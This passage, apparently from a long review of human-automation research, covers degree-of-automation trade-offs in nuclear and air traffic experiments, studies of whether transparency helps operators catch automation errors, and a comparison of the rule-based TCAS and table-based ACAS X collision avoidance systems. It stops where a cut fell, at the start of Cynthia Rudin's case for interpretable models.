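| Lower-degree aid only | Lower-degree aid | 42 percentage points more |

Participants with working highlighting noticed the conflict that the other aid had failed to resolve 23.6 seconds faster than people without highlighting. They often missed the conflict when the highlighting itself failed, apparently because they relied on it to show them where to look. Participants missed the most failures with the lower-degree aid alone, which is the opposite of what would be expected if only the degree of automation mattered.

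A simple aid is therefore a good backup only if it keeps working when the more advanced one fails. For instance, two programs that take aircraft positions from the same faulty radar feed are likely to fail together. A designer who adds highlighting as a backup to a system that resolves conflicts needs to check what the two share, such as sensors, software or a power supply.

In *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke argue that designers of AI decision aids often automate the person's analysis when they mean to support it, which may turn the decision-maker into a passive supervisor. They don't test this claim, but like the air traffic result, it suggests that people can fall out of the loop even when they still make every choice.

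### Does the trade-off hold for professionals?

Most participants in the meta-analysis were students. Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, looked separately at the four experiments with other participants. With more automation, airline pilots performed better in routine use, and military personnel in one experiment performed worse. The other two experiments, one with military personnel and one with air traffic controllers, showed no relation, and the one with controllers had a tau of zero on every outcome. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that there was little evidence for the lumberjack effect in complex work.

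These zeros are weaker evidence than they seem. Endsley pointed out in 2024 that one of the military studies had six participants and the other had three in each condition. The meta-analysis counted any nonsignificant difference as a tie, so small studies tended to produce zeros regardless of any trend in their data. According to Endsley, both military studies and the controller study had trends in the direction of the lumberjack effect, with p values of .16, .07 and .14. These trends are suggestive at best, but they don't support the conclusion that professionals are immune to the effect.

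*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reported a more realistic test. Eight licensed crews of three worked in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces the operation of a whole nuclear power plant. Each crew used a computer system for carrying out procedures at four degrees of automation, the lowest being manual work. The data came from an experiment that the Halden laboratory in Norway had run in 2002 for other purposes.

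Each scenario began with a routine test of the valves that relieve pressure in the reactor. One valve stuck open, which halted the automated procedure. The crew was supposed to shut a separate valve to stop the loss of coolant. After another disturbance, the reactor shut down automatically, which made the stuck valve a problem again. Afterwards, the operators rated how important measurements such as pressures and temperatures had been. The researchers scored situation awareness by comparing these ratings with those of experts.

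Jamieson and Skraaning found that situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, contrary to the lumberjack effect. The degree of automation accounted for about 30 per cent of the variation in situation awareness scores. They found no effect on workload or on how well crews dealt with the failure. But Jamieson and Skraaning acknowledge in their slides, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, that operators reported more out-of-the-loop difficulties at higher degrees of automation.

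### Five objections to the nuclear experiment

Wickens and colleagues argued that the experiment was not a proper test, for five reasons.

Another objection was that the automation itself did not fail. A valve stuck, while the procedure software worked as designed and might have helped the crew deal with the fault. Jamieson and Skraaning answered that the software could not proceed past the stuck valve. Endsley agreed with the other four objections but sided with Jamieson and Skraaning on this one, because many real failures start outside the automation. The scenario seems a fair test of automation that stops for an identifiable reason, but it has little bearing on automation that gives wrong guidance, as in the robotic-arm experiment.

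The awareness questionnaire used the wrong question, because an operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. Endsley added that ratings given at the end may reflect what the crew worked out later, not what it knew when the fault occurred. In a 2024 reply, Skraaning and Jamieson said that the crews had been dealing with the stuck valve throughout and that no awareness measure was well validated for this kind of work. They also said that the questionnaire was developed from an eye-tracking measure, whose correlation with answers to freeze probes had a magnitude of about 0.5 in two earlier studies. But this supports the eye-tracking measure rather than the questionnaire, so the rise in awareness is the least secure of their findings.

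Skraaning and Jamieson discounted the operators' own ratings, the results that best fitted the lumberjack effect, arguing that crews may have disliked the new automation or been unfamiliar with it. The ratings could reflect that or the lumberjack effect. They do not measure recovery, but they are a good reason to investigate a design further.

**Eight crews may be too few to detect a difference.** In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), a reply to Wickens and colleagues, Jamieson and Skraaning added data from two more scenarios in the same series. They again found no significant effect on response time (p = .78) or task performance (p = .70), and reported a 94 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the size they assumed (statistical power of .94). This makes a large effect less likely but does not rule out a small one, which could still matter in a nuclear plant.

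**The Halden experiment did not measure routine performance.** It therefore could not show whether crews gave up better recovery for better routine work. It could still test whether recovery gets worse as automation increases, the part of the claim that matters most for safety. The slides also report another experiment from 2002, in a simulator owned by the French utility EDF, that measured both. Automated procedures made routine work more efficient and had no detectable effect on handling failures. However, the participants were mostly engineers working alone, so this experiment lacks the main strength of the Halden one.

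### The dispute since 2024

Endsley added several possible explanations for the missing effect. Every crew met a stuck valve in all four scenarios, so only the first could have surprised them. Working through a checklist may also cause fewer out-of-the-loop problems than steering something continuously, particularly when the crew has no other task. The software's display may have been clear enough to prevent such problems. Finally, the lumberjack effect is probabilistic, so a few exceptions do not refute it.

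Skraaning and Jamieson replied that they had randomised the order of the conditions and that the crews had to handle several problems at once. Some crews never found the right solution, even though the same kind of fault kept returning. This suggests that the task stayed difficult. But after the first scenario, every crew had recently seen a similar fault, so later faults lacked the surprise of a first failure. Randomising the order keeps practice from systematically favouring one degree of automation, but it does not remove this familiarity.

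They also argued that because the lumberjack effect is supposed to be a general rule, its defenders should either demonstrate it in realistic work or revise it to specify when it applies. This seems fair. If clear displays or the absence of competing tasks can remove the effect, designers need to know about those conditions, and a warning that more automation makes recovery worse is too broad.

Endsley also cited a review of 26 automation-related aircraft accidents and incidents, 58 per cent of which involved reduced situation awareness or out-of-the-loop problems. These cases show that such problems occur among experienced crews outside the laboratory, but not that a higher degree of automation makes recovery worse, because a list of accidents leaves out the flights on which crews recovered.

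Wickens and colleagues have reasonable evidence for the trade-off in laboratory tasks. Jamieson and Skraaning did not find it in a realistic test with professionals, which is a good reason not to apply the laboratory results directly to a control room. But their result does not prove that crews can safely take over from any degree of automation.

More recent work with experienced people has not settled whether a higher degree of automation makes failures harder to recover from. Wickens describes an experiment in which 48 people with air traffic control experience used an aid that was always right until its advice for avoiding one conflict would have sent an aircraft into another. Participants resolved far fewer conflicts on this first failure, although a display of the aircraft's altitudes made the drop smaller (an example of transparency as a remedy). The experiment did not include a failure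 of a lower-degree aid, so it does not show whether a higher degree of automation made the drop larger.

### How rare do failures have to be?

Even where the trade-off is real, a higher degree of automation may be the better choice, depending on how often the automation fails and how much is lost each time. In an invented example, System A has a lower degree of automation and loses 2 units per case in routine use, perhaps through delays and small errors, and 20 when its automation fails. System B has a higher degree of automation and loses 1 unit per case in routine use, but 100 when its automation fails.

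Suppose both fail in a proportion p of cases. The average losses per case are:

- System A: 2(1 − p) + 20p = 2 + 18p
- System B: 1(1 − p) + 100p = 1 + 99p

System B is better when 1 + 99p is less than 2 + 18p, which is true when the failure rate p is below 1/81, or about 1.2 per cent. Below that rate, B's savings in routine use outweigh the extra harm from its failures. In general, the break-even rate is s/(s + h), where s is what B saves in each routine case and h is the extra harm when it fails. Here s is 1 and h is 80. If training reduced B's loss on failure from 100 to 60, h would fall to 40 and the break-even rate would rise to 1 in 41.

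The calculation treats the failure rate and the loss on failure as separate, but the out-of-the-loop mechanism links them. Suppose engineers halve both systems' failure rate from 1 in 50 to 1 in 100. If the losses on failure stay the same, B goes from being worse than A (2.98 units per case against 2.36) to being better (1.99 against 2.18). But if operators of the more reliable B monitor it less and practise less, its loss on failure might rise from 100 to 140. B's average would then be 2.39, making it worse than A again. Improving reliability can therefore bring less benefit than expected unless operators also keep up their skills.

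A designer has to estimate the losses and the failure rate for the particular system, because the meta-analysis reports tau, which gives the direction of an effect but not its size in delays, injuries or money. Even in this mild example, showing with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 81 would take about 240 independent cases in a row without a failure. If a failure could kill people, h would be far larger, so the break-even rate would be far lower and far more cases would be needed.

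## Whether transparency helps operators catch errors

In the calculation above, System B becomes a better choice if its operators lose less when the automation fails. A designer can reduce that loss by lowering the degree of automation, which keeps people involved but gives up some of the routine benefit. Wickens hopes that transparency can avoid this trade-off, a possibility he calls a "free lunch". Operators who can see what the automation is doing, and the data it is using, might catch its errors and still benefit from its help the rest of the time.

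To test whether transparency helps operators catch errors, researchers need separate results for right and wrong advice, because a display might improve average performance only by making operators accept good advice more often.

### Three levels of transparency

Many experimenters choose what to display using the situation-awareness-based agent transparency model, which Chen, Procci and colleagues published at the US Army Research Laboratory in 2014. Its three levels correspond to the three steps of situation awareness: perceiving, comprehending and projecting. The examples in the table come from van de Merwe and colleagues' descriptions of displays for a simulated robot that travels with a squad of soldiers.

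| Level | What the operator can see | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The automation's goals, status and proposed actions | A battery indicator and a numbered waypoint on a map |
| 2 | The reasoning behind them | A clock icon showing that the robot is giving priority to time |
| 3 | Projected outcomes and their uncertainty | A red box beside the clock for an expected delay, and a pale red border around an uncertain event |

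The levels are cumulative, so a level 3 display also contains everything from levels 1 and 2. This makes experiments harder to interpret. If people do better with all three levels than with level 1 alone, the improvement could come from the reasoning, the projections or both. Bhaskara, who reviewed this research for the Australian defence department's science agency, noted that the highest level, which shows the most information, did not always give the best result.

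### A side view of air traffic

The most direct support for the free lunch comes from the experiment described earlier, in which an air traffic aid gave bad advice for the first time. Fitri Trapsilawati ran it as part of doctoral research in Singapore. Controllers usually see traffic from above, in a view that doesn't picture climbs and descents. Half of the 48 participants also had a side view showing the aircraft's altitudes and the path that the aid recommended.

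Wickens reports that participants with the side view did slightly better than the others while the advice was correct, and that their performance dropped much less on the first failure. They also answered more questions about the traffic correctly, such as questions about the relative altitude of a particular flight.

The experiment measured both parts of the free lunch, and its participants had air traffic control experience and were caught by surprise. But the side view mainly showed the traffic, so it could help even a controller who had no aid. Wickens counts a clear picture of the automation's input as transparency, whereas other researchers study displays of the automation's reasoning. The result is therefore good evidence that people catch bad advice more often when they can see the relevant facts, but weaker evidence that seeing an aid's reasoning has the same effect.

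### Results across 17 studies

Van de Merwe and colleagues screened 1,575 papers for experiments on transparency in safety-critical work and kept 17. They grouped these studies by what the participants had to do.

| Participant's job | Studies | Situation awareness | Workload | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respond to the automation's proposals | 6 | One study, with conflicting results | No change | Three studies found better acceptance of correct proposals and rejection of incorrect ones, and one found no effect |
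| Supervise the automation and step in when needed | 5 | Better or unchanged | Mostly lower, but higher in one study | Mostly better, with one clear exception |
| Monitor only | 6 | Mostly unchanged | Mixed | One study measured it and found no effect |

The evidence is most encouraging for proposals, where the operator has a specific piece of advice to judge. It is most limited for pure monitoring, because most participants in those studies had nothing to do except watch. This gap matters because people who only watch are the most likely to lose track of what the automation is doing.

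The reviewers could not combine the results statistically because some studies reported too little data, so their summary counts the studies that found an effect but does not estimate its size. Twelve of the 17 studies used participants who were not experts in the task, and sample sizes ranged from 10 to 176.

### Accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice

In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), 131 students chose which of two uncrewed vehicles to send on each of 200 missions. The better choice depended on travel time, fuel consumption and how easily others could detect the vehicle, and the importance of each varied by mission. Conditions along the route, such as rain, also changed the figures. A program called the Recommender suggested which vehicle to send, but it was wrong on a quarter of the missions because it had overlooked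 a condition or miscalculated its effect.

Each participant used a low-transparency display for half of the missions and a high-transparency display for the other half. The low-transparency display showed how heavily the Recommender weighted time, fuel and detectability. The high-transparency display also showed which vehicle the Recommender rated better on each factor, which conditions it had included and how much it had added or subtracted for them. Participants could find the Recommender's mistakes by comparing these graphs with the map.

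| Measure | Low transparency | High transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 86% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 72% | 73% |
| Average time for a correct decision | 11.7 seconds | 10.7 seconds |
| Workload rating, from 1 to 10 | 4.5 | 4.2 |

Participants decided faster and with less effort when they had more information. Their overall accuracy also rose from about 82.5 to 86.5 per cent, but almost all of this gain came from missions on which the Recommender's advice was right. They caught hardly any more of its errors, although the evidence was on the screen.

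Signal detection theory, a method for separating how well people distinguish two cases from how readily they say yes, helps to explain this. Let H be the proportion of correct advice that people accept and F the proportion of wrong advice that they accept. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard normal curve. A higher d′ means that people distinguish right from wrong advice better, and a lower c means that they agree more readily. With high transparency, average d′ rose from 1.81 to 2.15, while c fell from −0.25 to −0.39. Participants had become better judges of the advice, but they had also become more inclined to accept it.

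These two changes almost cancelled out when the advice was wrong. Putting the average acceptance rates into the formulas suggests that participants would have rejected about 77 per cent of wrong advice, instead of 73, if their readiness to agree had stayed the same. Tatasciore and colleagues report a similar pattern in two of their earlier vehicle experiments, one on time pressure and the other on the effect of a second task.

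### Does it help to know how confident the automation is?

About half of the participants in the 2024 experiment also saw whether the Recommender was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. They knew these labels meant 90 or 60 per cent confidence, and the advice was right at those rates. Overall, they were neither more accurate nor faster than participants who did not see the labels, and their workload was no lower.

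Participants agreed more readily with the Recommender's advice when it was labelled highly confident, but the labels did not make them significantly better at telling right from wrong advice. They accepted 91 per cent of correct advice and rejected 64 per cent of wrong advice when the label was "highly confident", compared with 87 and 74 per cent when it was "somewhat confident". Each label appeared equally often, so the gains and losses roughly balanced. Adding the high-transparency display did not make the labels more useful for catching errors.

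Confidence information may work better when low-confidence advice is usually wrong. Tatasciore and colleagues describe a 2006 experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, in which pilots used an aid for dealing with ice on the aircraft. Its advice was right 89 per cent of the time when confidence was high and 25 per cent when it was low. Pilots given the confidence information showed less automation bias, and some rejected all low-confidence advice. That strategy would have been a mistake with the Recommender, whose less confident advice was still right more often than wrong.

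### When people check less

People may examine a transparent display less carefully once they have learned that the automation is usually right. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, using a similar vehicle task with 193 participants. The Recommender was reliable on either 65 or 90 per cent of missions. All participants could see its final scores for each vehicle, and half could also see how it had calculated them.

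Without the calculations, people made worse use of correct advice from the less reliable Recommender. The calculations removed this disadvantage because participants could see when its advice was good. To score a success, they also had to judge correctly whether the Recommender's information was accurate, so agreeing automatically was not enough.

The calculations did not help people reject wrong advice from the more reliable Recommender. Participants rejected 65 per cent of it with the calculations and 67 per cent without them. Those who saw the less reliable Recommender's calculations rejected 76 per cent of its wrong advice. Gegoff and colleagues think that people examined the reliable Recommender's calculations less closely, but they did not track eye movements, so they cannot rule out that participants looked at the calculations without understanding them. The rates are also imprecise,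 because participants with the more reliable Recommender saw at most 12 wrong recommendations each in 120 missions.

Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, directly measured how often participants checked automated advice. Participants could verify the advice with a calculator, but had to pay to use it. With a more transparent display, they used the calculator less and their decisions were no more accurate. Higher financial stakes made them check more and reject more wrong advice.

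Checking advice less saves effort if the display already gives people what they need to judge it, but is dangerous if the display only makes the advice look well founded. Van de Merwe and colleagues found no study in which transparency made decisions less accurate, but Tatasciore and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues in which it did. With more transparency, participants rejected less of the wrong advice and became worse overall at telling it from correct advice, so transparency can cause over-reliance as well as reduce it.

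### Three experiments with nuclear operators

Professionals supervising a large system do not always have a specific recommendation to check. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reported three experiments with licensed crews in a full-scope nuclear power plant simulator.

The first two experiments involved automation of individual parts of the plant, such as controllers and the interlocks that block unsafe actions. The transparent displays showed the automation's activity beside the equipment it affected. According to van de Merwe and colleagues, operators with these displays responded faster to disturbances, detected more abnormal readings, achieved more of their goals and found the work less demanding. In the second experiment, operators also rated their situation awareness higher when spoken messages included what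 had failed and why. In the first, the messages did not include the reason, and these ratings did not improve.

The third experiment used software that carried out procedures across the whole plant, including a start-up from cold. Operators in the transparent condition had extra displays listing the software's past, current and planned actions. The displays did not improve operators' situation awareness, workload or handling of disturbances. Operators with the displays detected fewer abnormal readings and checked system information less often than those without them.

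Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that operators could not monitor the plant and the software at the same time, and that the separate displays drew their attention away from the plant. But the third experiment changed both the kind of automation and where the information appeared, so a designer cannot tell from it whether automated procedures are inherently harder to make transparent or these displays were in the wrong place. A follow-up could test this by putting the same information about the software on the operators' normal plant displays.

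### Two meta-analyses

*Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use* (Short, 2026) reports the average effects from a 2023 meta-analysis of 81 studies by Sargent, Walters and Wickens. A positive number means that an outcome rose with transparency. By a common convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is moderate and 0.8 is large.

| Outcome | All cases | Routine tasks | Recovery from failure |
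|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | +0.81 | +0.72 | +1.12 |
| Dependence on the automation | +0.45 | +0.22 | +0.92 |
| Error rate | −0.99 | −1.02 | −0.44 |

If these averages are right, transparency reduces errors both in routine use and after automation failures, though the reduction after failures is less than half as large. Dependence also rose most after failures, which is surprising because people normally need to depend less on automation when it fails. The averages for errors and dependence may come from different experiments, so they do not establish that greater dependence reduced errors.

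Rajabiyazdi (2023), in *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making*, reached a more sceptical conclusion. She found 46 eligible experiments, of which 30 measured task performance. One of her analyses compared displays that revealed one additional type of information with displays that left it out, and only ten studies were suitable for it. She combined them with a random-effects model, which assumes that the true effect differs from study to study. The average effect is

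average = Σwᵢdᵢ / Σwᵢ, with wᵢ = 1/(vᵢ + T²)

where dᵢ is the effect in study i, vᵢ is the uncertainty in that estimate (its variance) and T² is how much the true effects vary between studies. In Rajabiyazdi, *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, she states that these ten studies do not support the conclusion that transparency improves task performance on average.

Transparency might not help in a new system even if its average effect were positive. Suppose the true effects average 0.3 and have a standard deviation of 0.4. About 95 per cent of them would lie between −0.5 and 1.1, so some designs would make performance worse. The range for a new system, called a prediction interval, is therefore more useful to a designer than the average alone.

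The two meta-analyses do not strictly contradict each other. Rajabiyazdi found no reliable average gain in ten studies, but there could still be a real gain, and Sargent and colleagues combined many more studies and several kinds of transparency. Rajabiyazdi made a narrower comparison to avoid mixing unlike displays, which made the result easier to interpret but left less data. She had not yet assessed the quality of the studies or publication bias, the tendency for positive results to be published more often.

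She also ran an experiment in which 24 chemical engineering students used a machine-learning model to judge the condition of hydraulic components. The display showed which measurements had influenced the model, the rules it had followed, or both. She found no evidence that these explanations improved performance, trust, workload or decisions about when to rely on the model, but an experiment this small could easily have missed a modest benefit.

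### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement probably comes from differences between the tasks. In the vehicle experiments, people had one recommendation to judge and up to 25 or 60 seconds to do it. The crew starting up a simulated nuclear plant first had to notice that something needed their attention, and a display of the automation's reasoning is less useful to people who see no need to look at it.

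The form of the display also matters. Gegoff and colleagues suggest that their participants worked faster with more transparency because the display used icons and graphs, whereas many earlier displays used text. In one study that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed, workload rose when the automation gave people more text to read.

The displays also differed in whether they added evidence or reasoning. The side view of air traffic gave controllers more evidence for judging the advice. In the vehicle experiments, the map already contained the evidence, and the extra transparency showed how the Recommender had used it. This may explain why the side view helped participants catch an error, while the graphs mostly helped participants accept correct advice. But this is only a hypothesis, because the experiments also used different participants, tasks and failures.

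Researchers also measure different outcomes, and average accuracy can improve even when people catch no more errors. In the 2024 vehicle experiment, participants knew the Recommender was imperfect and learned after every mission whether it had been right, so its 50 wrong recommendations were not surprising. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how people would respond to the first failure of an aid they had used for months. Results can also depend on how awareness is tested. One study in the review found an improvement with freeze probes but not with participants' own ratings.

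Finally, operators cannot detect some errors from the automation's reasoning. Short ran two experiments, with 208 and 163 participants, in which people used a snowfall forecast to decide whether to close a school. They were supposed to close it if more than 6 inches fell. The forecast was 70 or 90 per cent reliable, and some participants also saw the data behind it.

In the first experiment, the forecast was sometimes wrong because weather is hard to predict. The data agreed with the forecast, so checking them could not reveal the error. In the second, the program had miscalculated, and checking the data could reveal the error. Across both experiments, Short found trends suggesting that transparency helped most when the forecast was less reliable, as in the vehicle experiment by Gegoff and colleagues, but trends are only weak support for this pattern. Designers can still use the distinction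 between the two kinds of error to check whether a proposed display would show any sign of the failures that matter.

### Adjusting transparency to the operator

If people check an aid too little when they trust it, but too much information slows them down, a system could adjust its display as their trust and workload change. Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020) built an algorithm to do this in *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*.

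In their online simulation, participants searched 15 buildings as quickly as possible. A search took 3 seconds in light armour and 7 in heavy armour, but anyone who met gunmen while wearing light armour lost another 20 seconds. Each building had an even chance of containing gunmen. A robot looked inside first and recommended which armour to wear, and its advice was right 70 per cent of the time. It could present the advice in three ways:

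- **Low transparency:** the recommendation and whether the robot had detected gunmen.
- **Medium transparency:** the same information, with a bar showing the level of danger the robot had sensed.
- **High transparency:** all of this, with seven thermal images from inside the building.

The images were valuable because the recommendation alone was not accurate enough. When the robot reported no gunmen, there was still a 30 per cent chance that some were there. Light armour would then take an average of 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 23 = 9 seconds, compared with 7 for heavy armour. Someone who knew these odds and had no other evidence should have worn heavy armour every time.

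The algorithm cannot observe trust or workload, so it treats each as either low or high and estimates the probability of all four combinations. It infers trust from whether the person accepts the advice, and workload from how long they take to respond. The researchers fitted this model to data from 196 participants. The algorithm then repeats three steps:

1. It uses the person's last response to update the probabilities of the four combinations.
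2. For each level of transparency, it calculates the expected long-run reward, taking into account the current recommendation and whether the previous one was right.
3. It selects the level with the highest expected reward.

In symbols, it chooses the display D that maximises

Σ b(s) Q(s, r, e, D)

where b(s) is the estimated probability of state s, and Q is the expected long-run reward of using display D in that state, given the current recommendation r and the last experience e. The reward combines good decisions and quick responses:

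reward = ζ × decision reward + (1 − ζ) × response-time reward

The designer chooses how much weight, ζ, to give good decisions relative to speed, from 0 to 1. When the two had equal weight, the algorithm never showed the thermal images, because they took too long to examine. When ζ was 0.91 or 0.95, it showed them when the person's trust was probably very high, so people got the most evidence when they were most likely to accept the advice without it.

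Akash and colleagues tested three weights with two further groups of 100 and 97 people. The adaptive displays led to better decisions than low transparency but worse ones than constant high transparency, and response times were also in between. With a weight of 0.91, participants made better decisions than with constant medium transparency but took longer. The algorithm therefore lets designers trade accuracy against speed.

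The tests also do not establish that estimating trust made the difference. A system that switched randomly between low and high transparency might have produced intermediate results too, but the tests did not include one. The measure of trust is also narrow. In the fitted model, a person with high trust accepts the advice about 98 per cent of the time and a person with low trust almost always rejects it, so "trust" is close to a prediction of whether the person will agree. It does not distinguish someone who checked the evidence and agreed from someone who accepted the advice without checking.

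### What better error-catching is worth

A designer can use the break-even calculation to see how much a display's effect matters. System A lost 2 units per case in routine use and 20 when it failed, while System B lost 1 in routine use and 100 when it failed. If both systems failed at the same rate, B was the better choice when that rate was below 1 in 81 cases.

Suppose transparency halves B's loss on failure to 50 and leaves its routine performance unchanged, as in the free lunch case. B's failures then do 30 more harm than A's, down from 80 more, and the break-even rate becomes 1/(1 + 30), or 1 in 31. If both systems fail in 1 in 50 cases, B's average loss falls from 2.98 to 1.98, below A's 2.36.

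The other effects that researchers have found would lead to different answers. The sizes in this table are invented.

| Effect of transparency on System B | Routine loss | Loss on failure | B is better below a failure rate of |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 100 | 1 in 81 |
| Better recovery at no cost | 1 | 50 | 1 in 31 |
| Better recovery but slower routine work | 1.5 | 50 | 1 in 61 |
| Better routine work but no better recovery | 0.8 | 100 | About 1 in 68 |
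| More acceptance of wrong advice | 1 | 120 | 1 in 101 |

The 2024 vehicle experiment most resembles the fourth row, and the side view of air traffic most resembles the second. In the last row, a display intended to improve safety could change which system is better. With a failure rate of 1 in 90, B would be better than A if the display were absent but worse if it were present.

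## When the better-performing system is harder to explain

Designers can display a machine's reasoning only if the machine works in a way people can follow. If the best-performing methods are also the hardest to follow, safety and transparency already conflict at the design stage. Aircraft collision avoidance is a good test case because engineers have built two systems for the same job, one from hand-written rules and one from a computed table.

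### Rules written by hand

Collision avoidance equipment is the last layer of protection after flight planning and air traffic control, and it is most active in the final minute before a possible collision. The current system on most airliners is the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). It first warns pilots of nearby traffic. If the danger grows, it issues a resolution advisory, such as an instruction to descend at 1,500 feet per minute. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, describe the main steps:

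1. TCAS projects both aircraft forward at constant velocity. If they will soon be too close, it prepares an advisory.
2. It projects a climb and a descent, assuming that the pilot takes five seconds to respond, and picks the direction that leaves more vertical space.
3. Among the advisories in that direction, it picks the mildest one that gives enough separation.

Suppose the aircraft need 400 feet of separation and descending leaves more space than climbing. If stopping the current climb would give 250 feet and descending at 1,500 feet per minute would give 450, TCAS advises that descent rather than a steeper one.

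An engineer can trace an advisory through these steps, but predicting the effect of changing a rule is much harder because the full system has many more rules and they interact. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) reports that TCAS version 7.1 took nearly six years to develop and validate, although it made only a few changes.

Readable rules can also have surprising effects. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025) describes unnecessary advisories on parallel approaches, issued even though the aircraft's distance and estimated time to collision were both above their limits. The cause was a rule that stops the time estimate from rising once the aircraft are within 1.7 nautical miles of each other, so that TCAS can still react to a late turn.

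### A table computed in advance

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has funded a successor, ACAS X, since 2009. The version for airliners, ACAS Xa, has a table that gives a penalty score for every possible advisory in every situation. Five quantities define a situation: the difference in altitude, each aircraft's vertical speed, the current advisory, and the time until the aircraft lose horizontal separation.

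Engineers make the table in four steps:

1. They divide each quantity into intervals, which gives a finite number of situations.
2. They write a probability model of what could happen next. For example, the other aircraft may accelerate at random, and the pilot may respond late.
3. They assign a very large cost to a collision and smaller costs to issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory.
4. A computer starts at the moment of possible collision and works backwards, using a method called dynamic programming. For each advisory, it adds the immediate cost to the average cost of what could follow.

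In symbols, the computer calculates

Q(s, a) = c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) min Q(s′, a′)

where Q(s, a) is the expected total cost of advisory a in situation s, c is the immediate cost, and P is the probability that situation s′ comes next. The last term is the cost of the cheapest advisory in that next situation, which the computer has already worked out.

As an invented example, suppose a collision carries a penalty of 10,000 and an advisory carries a penalty of 10. If doing nothing leads to a collision in 1 in 100 cases and climbing does so in 1 in 1,000, the expected penalty is 100 for doing nothing and 10 + 10 = 20 for climbing, so ACAS X would advise a climb. If the chances were 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000, the expected penalty would be 1 for doing nothing and 10.1 for climbing, so ACAS X would issue no advisory.

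In flight, the sensors don't show exactly where the other aircraft is. ACAS X therefore looks up the costs of each option in several possible situations and averages them, giving more weight to likelier situations. It then adds costs for current conditions, such as being too low to descend safely, and selects the option with the lowest total, repeating the process every second.

### What people can read from the table

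Pilots lose little transparency when a table replaces the rules. Both systems issue a similar set of advisories without showing the calculation behind them, and pilots should respond to each advisory the same way under either system.

Engineers can look up the cost of each option in the table and plot the preferred advisory across many situations. In a simplified example by Katz and colleagues, the plot has a region just before a collision where the best action is no advisory, because neither a climb nor a descent would work in time. Without that explanation, the region looks like a mistake. An engineer can infer the explanation, but the table contains only numbers, each averaged over many possible futures.

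The costs are easier to interpret, and engineers adjust them instead of rewriting rules. Holland and colleagues describe nine versions of the table produced over fifteen months. The first three issued fewer alerts than TCAS but more instructions to climb or descend, which disrupt traffic most. The team raised the general cost of alerting and added a cost for advisories that required a vertical speed very different from the aircraft's current one. Later versions issued fewer disruptive advisories.

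Individual decisions are harder to follow in ACAS X than in TCAS, but the balance between collision risk and needless alerts is more explicit. TCAS spreads that balance across many rules. The ACAS X team tuned its penalties for collisions and alerts until the system behaved well, so the penalties do not represent a considered judgment of how bad a collision is.

### How much better does ACAS X perform?

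The standard safety measure is the risk ratio, which is the probability of a near mid-air collision with the system divided by the probability without it, so a lower ratio is better. A near mid-air collision occurs when two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) compared the systems in simulated encounters equivalent to about thirty billion flight hours. The table also includes the early prototype that Holland and colleagues tested, and FAA studies described in EUROCONTROL's guide.

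| Study | Collision risk with ACAS X compared with TCAS | Alerts compared with TCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Holland and colleagues, US prototype | Risk ratio of 1.48% instead of 3.60% | 50% fewer |
| FAA studies of ACAS Xa | 20% improvement in safety | 65% fewer |
| EUROCONTROL, European traffic | Risk ratio of 3.7–4.2% instead of 4.9% | About 60% fewer |

TCAS performed better than ACAS Xa in some conditions. EUROCONTROL found it more effective between 5,000 and 13,500 feet when both aircraft had collision avoidance systems. ACAS Xa also issued advisories in only 85 per cent of very close encounters, compared with 97 per cent for TCAS. In the encounters without advisories, the aircraft were converging very slowly, and the lack of an advisory did not reduce safety in the simulations.

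These results come from simulations, and accident statistics could not replace them soon. According to Katz and colleagues, airliners fly about 75 million hours a year and collide in mid-air about once every 650 million hours. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a new system keeps the collision rate below that level would take almost 2 billion flight hours without a collision, or about 26 years even if every airliner had the system. The European risk ratios also assume that pilots follow their advisories, but EUROCONTROL found from radar data that pilots were correctly following only 55 per cent of initial advisories after eight seconds. In simulations where one pilot did not follow the advisory, EUROCONTROL found a larger safety gain over TCAS, about 47 per cent.

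The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) called the benefits limited in its *Notice of Proposed Amendment 2023-04* (2023), partly because the existing risk was already very low. It rejected a compulsory refit as too expensive for a minor gain in safety. The difficulty of reading the table was not among its objections to a mandate. EASA's *Opinion No 03/2024* (2024) proposed letting airlines choose either system, and FlightGlobal reported that EU legislation allowing this would enter into force on 10 March 2025.

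ACAS Xa performs better and is harder to follow, but that does not prove that good performance requires opacity. It also makes more use of satellite-based position reports, and EUROCONTROL's estimate of its safety gain rose from 16 to 24 per cent when the other aircraft broadcast them. A readable set of rules that used the same data and allowed for uncertainty might close some of the performance gap.

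### Do accurate models have to be opaque?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people making high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models instead of trying to explain opaque ones. An interpretable model is one that people can follow directly, such as a short list of rules. Rudin's case had three main parts:

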